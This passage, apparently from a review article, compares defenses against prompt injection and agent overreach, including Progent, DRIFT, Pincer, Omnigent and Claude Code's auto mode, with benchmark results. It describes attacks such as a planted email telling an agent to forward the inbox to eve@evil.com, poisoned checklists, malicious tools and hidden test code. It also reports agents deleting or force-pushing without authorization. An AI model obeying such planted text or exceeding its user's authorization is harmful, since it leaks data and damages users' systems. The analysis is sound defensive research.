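1. A model sees the request, the tools and the call the agent has just made, but not the result of the call. It answers whether the result could make a change necessary. After sending an email, for example, the answer should be no.
2. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and the current policy and proposes a new policy.
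3. A logic solver compares the two policies. If the new one only removes allowed calls, Progent applies it immediately. If it adds any, an approver has to accept it first.

Because the model in step 1 doesn't see the call's result, a planted instruction in that result can't trigger an update after a call that shouldn't lead to one. This doesn't help much when the agent reads email, because an email can reveal new needs. The check in step 1 will therefore often lead to an update, and in step 2 the model reads the planted instruction in full.

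### Narrowing and expansion

Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P' is a narrowing of P if

A(P') ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. If a new policy replaces the recipient Alice with Bob, it doesn't allow more calls than before, but it is still an expansion because the old policy would have blocked a message to Bob.

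For each tool, Progent checks whether the new policy would allow any arguments that the old one would block. A policy allows a call if at least one allow rule matches its arguments and no forbid rule does. An argument can take endlessly many values, so Progent can't try every call. It turns both policies into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true).

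Suppose the old policy allows Slack messages to anyone and the new one allows them only to `alice`. The solver finds no call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't, so the change is a narrowing. If the policy instead changes from `alice` to anyone, the solver can find a newly allowed call, such as a message to `eve`, so the change is an expansion.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but can't grow, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that proposes the updates.

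However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the first policy is good, and an attacker may be able to exploit narrowings too. If the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, an attacker could plant text that leads the model to restrict the recipient to the attacker. The solver would classify this as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking. The attacker would gain no new permission, but the agent could then send Slack messages only to the attacker, so the user's own message would fail.

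Progent also supports handwritten generic rules, which take priority over the inferred policy in every task. The paper states that the combined policy satisfies A(generic, P) ⊆ A(generic), but this is wrong as written. The generic policy alone would block a call that no generic rule mentions, but the inferred policy can still allow it. However, the inferred policy can never allow a call that a generic rule forbids.

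### Alice's to-do list, step by step

Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent with a request to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only one call, a search for an email with her address and the right subject line.

| Step | The agent's call | What comes back | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_emails`, for Alice's list | Summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack | Adds `read_emails`, `get_slack_info` and `send_slack_msg`. This is an expansion, so it needs approval. |
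| 2 | `get_slack_info` | The user's Slack name is `alice` | Limits Slack messages to `alice`. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect immediately. |
| 3 | `read_emails`, latest 20 | One email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | None, if the model ignores the instruction or the approver refuses to add `send_email`. |
| 4 | `send_email`, to Eve | An error message | None |
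| 5 | `send_slack_msg`, to `alice` | The summary is posted | None |

The enforcer blocks the email to Eve in step 4, and the agent then finishes the task.

The solver can't distinguish the expansions in steps 1 and 3, because in both, the text of an email leads the model to propose a tool that the policy doesn't include. The user pointed to Alice's email and not to the one with the planted instruction, but the solver can't take this into account, so the approver has to.

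Progent's approver can accept every expansion, refuse every expansion, follow rules for particular tools or ask a person. If it refused everything, the agent would never get the Slack tool, and the task would end at step 1. If it accepted everything, a fooled model could add `send_email` at step 3. Rules that accept new reading and Slack tools automatically and send email requests to a person could work, but someone would have to write them without knowing what was on Alice's list. Even a careful person would still have to decide whether asking for "Alice's to-do list" authorizes everything Alice put on it.

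### What the Progent tests show

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling policy updates on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and as the model that writes and updates the policies.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates on, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
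| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Attack success fell by 38.9 percentage points, and the first policy alone accounts for 37.4 of them. AgentDojo's requests mostly spell out the task, which favors policies written in advance. Updates that approve every expansion improved both security and utility compared with keeping the first policy unchanged.

Progent's main result, the 1.0%, comes from runs that approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, which is a reasonable worst case. But the solver's verdict made no difference in these runs, because Progent applied every update, whether it narrowed or expanded the policy. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o writes good policies and is seldom fooled while revising them, not evidence for the formal guarantee. The runs that refused every expansion did rely on the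 guarantee, but they could improve on the 1.0% by at most one percentage point.

On AgentDojo, the researchers also wrote generic rules that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. Generic rules take priority over inferred policies, so the inferred policies couldn't restrict these tools, even when a task didn't need them. This probably helped utility, because an inferred policy couldn't block a task by leaving out a lookup the task needed.

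The runs with human review used an idealized reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. A user who has to approve a long list of rules may do worse.

Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that approval requires little effort from users. But a task can involve several updates. If a task involved five, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, the user would be asked for approval at least once in about 27% of tasks. The share would presumably be higher for action-open requests, which are rare in AgentDojo.

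The researchers also excluded two attacker goals from the travel suite, both of which try to steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it. But a permission policy can't stop these attacks, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. The suite has 20 user tasks, so the exclusion removes 40 of the original 629 cases.

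On Agent Security Bench, Progent ran without generic rules and cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, while utility stayed close to the undefended agent's. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of ordinary tools and seemed relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell these tools from ordinary ones without knowing which to trust. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, attack success fell to zero.

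Progent also helps agents that already resist most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it cut attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. The team then tested attacks on the update step, including a planted instruction to permit the tools the attack needed, again with every expansion approved. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often. Ma and colleagues tested five defenses that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on a GPT-4o mini agent, using an attacker that repeatedly rewrites its text according to what succeeds. The rewritten attacks got past every defense except Progent.

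An attacker who can alter tool descriptions has a better method of attack, as the test with poisoned descriptions showed. Progent also can only check calls it intercepts. Its proxy mode works with existing agents without changes to their code, but can't check tools built into the agent.

### DRIFT: a plan and checks on departures from it

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has one model write a plan at the start and other models judge any departure from it.

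1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task. For each call it adds a checklist of argument values, including which values must come from earlier calls.
2. When the agent proposes a call, DRIFT compares it with the sequence and the checklist, and runs it if both match.
3. If a call departs from the sequence, a model classifies the tool as reading data, changing data or acting on third parties, such as by sending email. DRIFT lets reading calls run. For the other two, a model answers whether the agent is still working on the user's task. If it answers yes, DRIFT runs the call and adds it to the plan. If it answers no, DRIFT asks the user.
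4. After each call, another model looks in the result for instructions that conflict with the request, and software masks them before the agent sees the text.

The checklist stops attacks that use a permitted tool because it checks the tool's arguments. For example, if the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a planted request to book one from London to New York fails the check.

In step 3, the model that judges a departure receives the request, the planned sequence and the sequence so far. It doesn't receive the text the agent has read, so a planted instruction can't influence it directly. But this also leaves it little information for judging departures in the case of Alice's to-do list. If the sequences contain only tool names, as the planned one does, a Slack message and an email to Eve could look equally compatible with doing whatever Alice asked.

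The researchers added DRIFT's parts one at a time and tested each combination on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Frozen plan and checklist | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with masking | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
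| Masking alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

The frozen plan lowered benign utility by about 20 percentage points. Allowing departures from the plan recovered about 15 of those points but more than doubled the attack success rate, as one would expect when a policy starts to accept new calls during a task. Masking brought attack success back down, but it relies on a model to recognize attacks, which the rest of the design is meant to avoid. When Li and colleagues tested text telling the masking model there was nothing to remove, attack success rose only to 2.1%. A more persistent automated search reached 2.0%.

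The frozen and changing plans performed similarly on tasks with one or two calls. On tasks with three or more, the frozen plan completed far fewer tasks, while the changing plan held steady.

DRIFT was tested on six AgentDojo tasks that, like the request about Alice's list, depend on an outside source for their real content. The undefended agent completed 25.7% of these tasks, DRIFT completed 17.8%, and CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program, completed none.

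Li and colleagues also ran Progent themselves. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the two systems had similar attack success rates, 1.7% for DRIFT and 2.2% for Progent. With GPT-4o mini, the rates were 1.4% and 9.4%. They explain that a weak model finds it easier to classify a tool or answer a yes-or-no question than to write a whole new policy. That is plausible, but masking must account for some of the gap, since DRIFT without masking had a rate of 5.4%.

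### What happens when every task requires replanning

AgentDojo is of little use for testing policy updates, because few of its tasks make the agent change its plan. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built AgentDojo, suggested adding tasks that an agent can't solve by choosing its tools in advance. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn entirely from tasks that require replanning. It has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, GitHub and everyday settings, and a task takes 7.1 steps on average.

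Each task also includes at least one legitimate instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow. For example, a bank may refuse a transfer above $500 until the agent verifies the account with a one-time password sent by email. The user asked only for a purchase, so a policy derived from the request probably wouldn't allow the agent to read the inbox. The bank's message also has the same form as a prompt injection, because both are instructions in untrusted content.

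The table shows the number of tasks completed without an attack and the attack success rate for two of the twelve models tested.

| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 60 | 37.8% | 43 of 60 | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 5 of 60 | 4.2% | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0 of 60 | 0% |
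| Progent | 4 of 60 | 1.7% | 10 of 60 | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 18 of 60 | 0.8% | 17 of 60 | 0.2% |

The low attack success rates of CaMeL and the tool filter mean little, because both also prevented nearly every task. Agents completed no tasks with CaMeL, whichever model they used, and very few with the tool filter, since both defenses fix their choices before the agent has read anything.

Progent's result is more surprising because Progent can revise its policies. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. AgentDyn's tasks come with an average of 33 tools, many more than AgentDojo's. Progent's update rules may make the problem worse, because a mistaken narrowing takes effect immediately, while undoing it requires the model to notice the mistake and propose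 an expansion.

Better models didn't solve the problem. Progent's best result was 17 tasks with Kimi K2.5, which completed 43 without a defense. GPT-5.1 completed one task with DRIFT, compared with 37 without a defense.

For GPT-4o, completing 14 fewer tasks could be worthwhile to cut attack success from 37.8% to 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks without DRIFT, so adding DRIFT prevented very few, and the model completed 26 fewer tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. Attacks they wrote specifically for AgentDyn's scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a defense, and a determined attacker might do better.

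These tests probably understate what the systems could do with a user present. The researchers instructed the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, and DRIFT's own evaluation counts a request to the user as a refusal. An available user could have approved the password lookup. Three of AgentDyn's authors also helped build DRIFT, which did better than Progent with most of the models.

### Fixed rules that respond to events

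A system can also respond to new information without rewriting its policy, if the rules specify in advance how events change what they allow. *ROPE* (2026) does this for argument values. At the start, a model reads the request, trusted facts about the user's account and a reviewed table of sensitive parameters, and picks a policy for each parameter. This model never reads tool results. The policies stay fixed, but the set of values they accept grows as the agent finds new ones in acceptable sources.

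In Alice's case, a rule could accept a Slack name only if it comes from the user's own account. The value `alice` would become acceptable once `get_slack_info` returned it. An address that appeared only in a stranger's email would never become acceptable, however the email was worded. *ROPE* includes a proof that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter guarded this way. But the guard would also block a correct value that comes from an email, as when a user asks the agent to pay an invoice someone has sent. The model that picks the policies has to foresee this from the request.

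*Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, describes a similar idea in a product from Databricks, a data and AI company. Omnigent is an open-source layer, still in alpha, that runs on top of existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An Omnigent policy is a function that receives each event in a session, along with its own stored notes on what has happened so far. It then updates the notes and either allows, denies or changes the action, or asks the user.

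One of Omnigent's built-in policies controls Google Drive. By default, the agent can write only to documents it created in the same session, so each new document gives it another write permission. Progent would require approval for this expansion, but Omnigent doesn't, because the rule's author decided in advance that it is safe. Once the agent opens a document marked confidential, it can write only to documents in the confidential set, so it can't copy secrets into a less protected file.

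Another built-in policy stores the user's first prompt and checks every tool call against it. An agent asked to update a slide presentation can edit that presentation but can't use GitHub. The policy comes from the task but stays fixed, so if the user asked the agent to follow Alice's list, the prompt would give the policy very little to check tool calls against.

Another policy keeps a running risk score. Sinha and Zaharia's *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks* demonstrates it on an agent that reviews a company's vendors. An attacker has edited the team's checklist to add a step that emails the finished report to an outside "compliance archive". Without the policy, the agent sends confidential prices to that address. With the policy, each vendor document the agent opens adds 30 points, and the agent can't send email once the score reaches 50, so it can't send the report after opening two documents.

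A rule that limited reports to the reviewers' mailing list would have caught this attack and let the legitimate report through, although Sinha and Zaharia claim that no rule about a single action could have caught it. The risk score blocks the legitimate report along with the attack, because any review that involves two documents goes over the limit. The policy can ask a person for approval instead of blocking the email, but that person then has to notice the unfamiliar address. The score would be more useful when nobody can list the legitimate recipients in advance.

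Omnigent also prevents the agent from weakening its own restrictions. The agent has no tool for removing or editing a policy, it needs the user's approval to add one, and a denial from any policy overrides permission from the others. Progent also relies on approval, but its approver must judge a change that a model proposed after reading untrusted text. In Omnigent, people write the rules before the session starts.

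## Can permission be decided when the agent needs it, from what is known of the user?

A system can start the agent with almost no permissions and, each time it asks for something specific, judge whether the user's words and earlier choices cover the request. Deciding whether the agent may read `/taxes/w2.txt` for a task is easier than predicting which files the task will need. But the agent may have read a malicious instruction by the time it asks, so an attacker may have shaped the request.

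### How Pincer decides on a file

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides permissions as they are needed, for agents that work through a command line. The agent can see the names and locations of the user's files but can't open them at first. To get a file, it calls a tool with the file's path, the kind of access it needs and a reason. A second model, which the paper calls the user's "digital twin", grants or denies the request. The operating system enforces the decision, and any access granted ends with the task. If the second model keeps refusing something the agent needs, it can refer the question to the user.

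Pincer controls access to files rather than commands because a command can hide what it does. An agent could put an instruction to delete everything into a harmlessly named script, and a check on commands would examine only `python3 test.py`. The script still has to go through the operating system to reach each file. However, Pincer can't detect when an agent copies one permitted file over another, so Rathee and colleagues recommend also checking tool calls.

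The second model's trusted context contains the user's current and past requests and any permissions the user has granted. That isn't enough for a request like "Summarize my tax documents", which doesn't give the documents' location, so Pincer also records which files the agent used for each earlier request. If the agent read two files in `/taxes` last time, the second model can infer that a similar request covers that folder.

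An attacker can exploit this record, because people other than the user can choose file names. Suppose an attacker adds a file called `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a code repository that the user shares. When the user asks for a tax summary, both the agent and the second model may mistake the file for a misplaced tax return.

Pincer prevents this by replacing each part of a path with a random-looking code computed with a secret key, so `taxes/w2.txt` might become `a3321a/ddd9dd`. The same name always gets the same code, so the second model can tell when the agent reuses a file or when two files share a folder, but can't see their names. An ordinary hash, which computes the code without a key, would be weaker because a language model may have seen the hashes of common words in training.

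Scrambling also seems to hide useful matches between the request and the file path. If the user asks the agent to fix `export.py`, the request contains the real name but the path is scrambled. Without a record of earlier use, the second model can apparently judge the file only by its folder.

### Why three votes must agree

The second model votes three times on each request, with different information each time.

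1. The first vote uses the user's requests and permissions, the scrambled record of past access and the scrambled path. It includes no free text that an attacker could have written.
2. The second vote adds the file's contents, the agent's reason and its earlier requests in the session. This allows rules such as "open a file only if it contains no secrets".
3. The third vote uses the same information as the first, plus a policy that the second model wrote when the user's request arrived.

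The second vote can't decide alone, because an attacker may have written the file and influenced the agent's reason. The third vote guards against a task that grows gradually. Suppose a user asks the agent to review `changelog.txt` and apply its pending changes to `export.py`, but an attacker has added another job to the changelog. After reading it, the second model might approve access to the files for that job as a natural next step. The policy was written before the agent read the changelog, so it gives an independent estimate of what the request needed.

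Pincer writes this policy from the real file names, then scrambles it. The real names make the policy more informative, which the paper credits with cutting attack success from 40% to 20%. But a misleading name can also influence the policy, so Pincer keeps the policy out of the first vote.

Access requires all three votes, or in symbols

grant = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ v₃

so an attacker who wins the second and third votes still fails if the first refuses. Rathee and colleagues state this as a theorem: Pincer never grants a request that the first vote would deny. It follows directly from the formula, and it doesn't show that the first vote is right. The record of past access also includes files that the second model itself granted. If it wrongly grants a file once, the next request for that file will look like a habit, and scrambling the names does nothing about that.

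Requiring all three votes to agree also blocks more legitimate requests. If each vote wrongly refused 3% of the files a task needs, independently of the others, together they would refuse about 9%.

### How Pincer compared with a policy written in advance

No existing test included a long history with one user, so Rathee and colleagues had language models generate one. They created a fictional software developer with 40 past requests and a fictional litigator with 60, each with a set of files. They wrote 138 attack samples and 161 benign ones. In each attack sample, the attacker wants the agent to open a particular forbidden file. They assumed that the attacker already controls the agent, so the test measures whether the second model refuses.

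The evaluation compared Pincer with four other ways of deciding whether an agent may access a file. Two were adaptations of Conseca that write a file policy when the user's request arrives. In one, code checks each file against the policy, and in the other, based on the version of Conseca in Gemini CLI, a model does. The other two had no policy and used a model to judge each file request as it came. One gave the model only general safety instructions, and the other gave it the user's full history but none of Pincer's protections. The percentages count only cases in which the agent asked for the file in question.

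| System | Forbidden requests granted: developer | Forbidden requests granted: litigator | Benign requests granted: developer | Benign requests granted: litigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with general instructions | 48.9% | 30.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Judge with the user's history | 61.9% | 32.6% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Policy written in advance, checked by code (adapted from Conseca) | 63.5% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
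| Policy written in advance, checked by a model (adapted from Conseca) | 59.8% | 18.2% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 8.1% | 89.7% | 90.9% |

Pincer granted at most about half as many forbidden requests as either system with a policy written in advance. It also granted fewer benign requests, by 2 to 5 percentage points for the developer and 6 to 7 points for the litigator. Its advantage was clearest against files named and placed to look as if they belonged elsewhere. Both adaptations of Conseca read real file names when they write the policy, and the original prototype also trusted file names.

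The table gives little evidence that knowing the user's habits improves decisions. The judge with the history granted more forbidden requests than the judge without it, and at most 2.5 points more benign ones. The judge with the history also kept notes that an attacker could corrupt, which may have cancelled out a real benefit. The researchers didn't test Pincer without the history, so its improvement may come entirely from isolating the second model, scrambling the names and requiring three votes.

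Granting 28.4% of forbidden requests is a high failure rate, although a real attacker would first have to take control of the agent. The difference between the two users is hard to interpret because the developer's tests ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the litigator's on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Real people are probably less consistent than two users written by a language model, which would make their habits harder to learn.

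Pincer also uses many tokens. The other defenses used 2 to 5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and Pincer used another 2 to 3 times on top of that. If those factors multiply, Pincer used 4 to 15 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. About half of Pincer's token use comes from the second model reasoning through the user's whole history for every file. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce this by condensing the history into standing rules and deciding on several files at once.

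### How Claude Code infers authorization

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used auto mode that also decides permission at the moment of action. A classifier, which is a second language model, reviews tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that tool results are left out because they can contain planted instructions, and the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a dangerous step. When Anthropic tested a version that included tool results and explanations, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only tool calls,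 it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the user never identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else. The classifier doesn't receive search results, so it also can't determine whether the agent found a job's identifier or made it up.

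How specific the user has been matters most for risky actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked whatever the user writes.

The classifier covers only part of what the agent does, because Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without consulting it. Pincer checks exactly those actions, so the two systems could work well together.

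### How often auto mode gets authorization wrong

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The two error rates depend on each other. A fast yes-or-no check first missed 6.6% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower check then reviews the flagged calls, which removes nearly all the false alarms but lets some dangerous actions through.

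In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, or treated one earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Attempts to fix this by rewriting the instructions did more harm than good. Mistaking other things for consent is the main difficulty with inferring permission from a user's words and past choices, because a long session nearly always contains something that resembles approval.

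Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

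The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. Even so, the gap is large enough that a more careful group of users might not close it. But the comparison only tests whether clearly dangerous commands are recognized, which is a different problem from deciding whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push.

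Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After this change, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, down from 12%. Auto mode has done much worse in independent stress tests than in Anthropic's own, and Rathee and colleagues cite a study in which it allowed most unsafe operations.

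Auto mode doesn't learn a user's habits by itself. Users can describe the servers and repositories they trust, and a setup command can draft that description from the commands in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it later. If a misled agent contacted an attacker's server in one of those sessions, that server could presumably appear in the draft, so the user needs to read it carefully.

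### Predicting what the user would answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict users' permission decisions directly. Earlier predictors for phone apps covered a short, fixed list of data types, but agents keep encountering new ones.

In one study, 205 people recruited online trained an imaginary assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests for data, such as a tax tool's request for a Social Security number, and chose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. Five of the requests included data the task didn't need.

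The prediction system combines two methods. A language model predicts the participant's next answer from their earlier decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy. A second method, of the kind online shops use for recommendations, bases its predictions on people with similar past decisions, and the language model also receives the most confident of these predictions.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused, or about 350 of 2,319. Limiting it to confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but it decided only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user.

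Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions to learn from, and decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8 points. Users had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data, so a system that always shared would have been right 69% of the time, slightly above the 66.9%. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because that system would also have shared everything users wanted to keep private.

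The test also used only the "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of all answers. In the rest, users wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The 85.1% therefore applies to the decisions users were surest about, which are probably also the easiest to predict.

Predictions were least accurate for sensitive data, where people disagree most. Accuracy was 59.1% for payment details, mostly because the system refused to share them when the user would have agreed. The system also did badly for people whose choices varied between areas of life. For one participant, who shared data freely for travel and health but not for shopping and finance, it was right only 49% of the time.

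Perfectly predicting what a user would share would still not give least privilege, because people share more than a task needs. When participants thought unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They also shared 38% of the data they correctly judged unnecessary. AutoCog had a similar problem on Android, where it learned from developers who requested permissions their apps didn't use.

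Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, address a different weakness of such predictions. Some permissions depend on others. An agent can't place an order unless it may also fill a cart and use the credit card, but a system that predicts each permission separately might allow the order and refuse the card. Their model, PATH, calculates the probability that a user permits an action as

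P(action) = q × P(first prerequisite) × P(second prerequisite) × …

where q is the estimated probability that the user permits the action once all its prerequisites are allowed. If the estimates are 0.9 for the cart, 0.5 for the card and 0.8 for q, the order gets 0.36. The result can never exceed the probability of any prerequisite, so the contradiction can't arise. Cui and colleagues suggest using the predictions to put together a group of permissions for the user to approve at once, which keeps the final decision with the user.

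### What a past approval is worth

Learning from past choices works only if those choices reflect what users want. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on the user's earlier approvals. In its test, the agent checked in less often and skipped review of low-risk plans because a simulated user had approved 95% of requests. Security-sensitive files still required review.

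Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and its study with paid testers suggests that many people approve without reading. A system that treated those approvals as considered decisions would class almost everyone as permissive, and users who had stopped paying attention would get the fewest chances to object. Pincer has a similar weakness because it treats past approvals as trusted context and assumes that the user makes safe decisions.

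Turning one careful decision into a general rule can also be a mistake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) discusses Janus, a system whose assistant does this. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one. Having users write the rules may not help either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users had written in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it.

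*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes a safer way to use past decisions. Its system allows a call only if the current policy covers it, and otherwise blocks the call or asks the user. The user's answers refine the policy, so similar calls need fewer questions later. This prevents the system from granting permission on a guess, but a careless answer can still widen the policy.

A user's decisions about plans may be better evidence of what they want than their answers to individual permission prompts. Claude Code users reject only 3% of those prompts, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan shows the whole task at once and comes up less often, so people probably read it more carefully. A system that learns from its user might therefore do better to give decisions about plans more weight.

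## How much security do these policies buy, and how many tasks do they cost?

Most of the earlier systems cut attack success to a few percent in their designers' own tests. The table below adds two newer ones. Shavit's intent-graph audit checks tool calls against a plan that a model writes from the request. In *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), a model judges the file and network operations that a coding agent's tools attempt. Each cell gives the figure without the defense, then with it.

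| System | Agent's model | Test set | Attack success | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, 76 tasks | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Intent-graph audit | GPT-4o, recorded runs | AgentDojo, 76 tasks | 45.7% → 2.0% | 67.1% → 42–49%, estimated |
| Conseca | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 tasks, one planted email | Worked → blocked | 70% → 60% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About level, published only as a chart |
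| DRIFT | GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o | AgentDyn, 60 tasks | 37.8% → 0% | 53% → 0% |
| Pincer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | File requests for one fictional developer | 93.2% → 28.4% | 72.8% → 89.7% |
| AgentBouncer | GPT-5.6 Luna | 340 attacks on a coding agent | 99.4% → 10.6% | 71.5% → 72.9% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other, because even the results for an undefended agent vary between tests. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o without a defense 45.7% of the time in Shavit's data and 39.9% in Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, partly because the two used different versions of the model and the Progent tests left out two attacker goals.

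The attacks vary more. AgentDojo plants instructions in data that the agent reads, while in Pincer's test the attacker already controls the agent. CaMeL's row comes from AgentDyn, which is the worst case for a program fixed in advance.

Pincer's utility figure is the share of cases in which the agent could open the one file it needed, not the share of tasks it completed. The reported figure is 17 points higher with Pincer than without it, but Pincer can't have given the agent more access, because the undefended agent could already open every file. The figure with Pincer includes only cases in which the agent asked for the file, while the figure without it presumably includes every case.

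### One system on two kinds of attack

Joos and Pradel tested DRIFT on attacks quite unlike AgentDojo's. They took 85 attacker goals, such as deleting a system file or stealing credentials, and paired them with real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. They delivered each goal to the agent in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks.

| How the attack arrives | No defense | DRIFT | AgentBouncer |
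|---|---|---|---|
| A command added to the task description | 97.7% | 34.1% | 12.9% |
| A malicious tool | 100% | 100% | 7.1% |
| A planted script that the description calls a mandatory check | 100% | 100% | 15.3% |
| Code hidden in the repository's tests | 100% | 100% | 7.1% |
| All 340 attacks | 99.4% | 83.5% | 10.6% |

DRIFT compares tool calls with its plan, and these calls look ordinary. One malicious tool, `validate_patch`, does check the agent's code change, but it also deletes a system file. The instruction to run the planted script was part of the task description, so DRIFT included the script in its plan and then enforced that step.

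The retest is somewhat unfair to DRIFT, which was built for agents with a fixed set of tools. Joos and Pradel adapted it to an agent that can run any shell command by letting the plan contain loose steps such as "run tests", which probably left its checklist of argument values with little to check. Still, a success rate of 1.4% on AgentDojo is weak evidence of how well DRIFT would protect a coding agent that runs other people's code.

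AgentBouncer works at a lower level, intercepting system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, before they take effect. Preset rules settle the routine ones, and a model judges the rest by how necessary and safe they are for the task. Most of the attacks that got through had goals that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. When the researchers removed the model and denied everything outside the preset rules, no attack succeeded, but 13.9% of ordinary tool calls failed, compared with 0.25% with the model.

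### What each part of the intent-graph audit adds

Shavit's audit makes it possible to measure the effect of each part of a policy separately. Before the agent starts, GPT-5.2 reads the request and the tool catalogue and writes a graph of steps. Each step lists the tools the agent may use, conditions on any arguments that the request determines, and any steps that must come first. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the graph.

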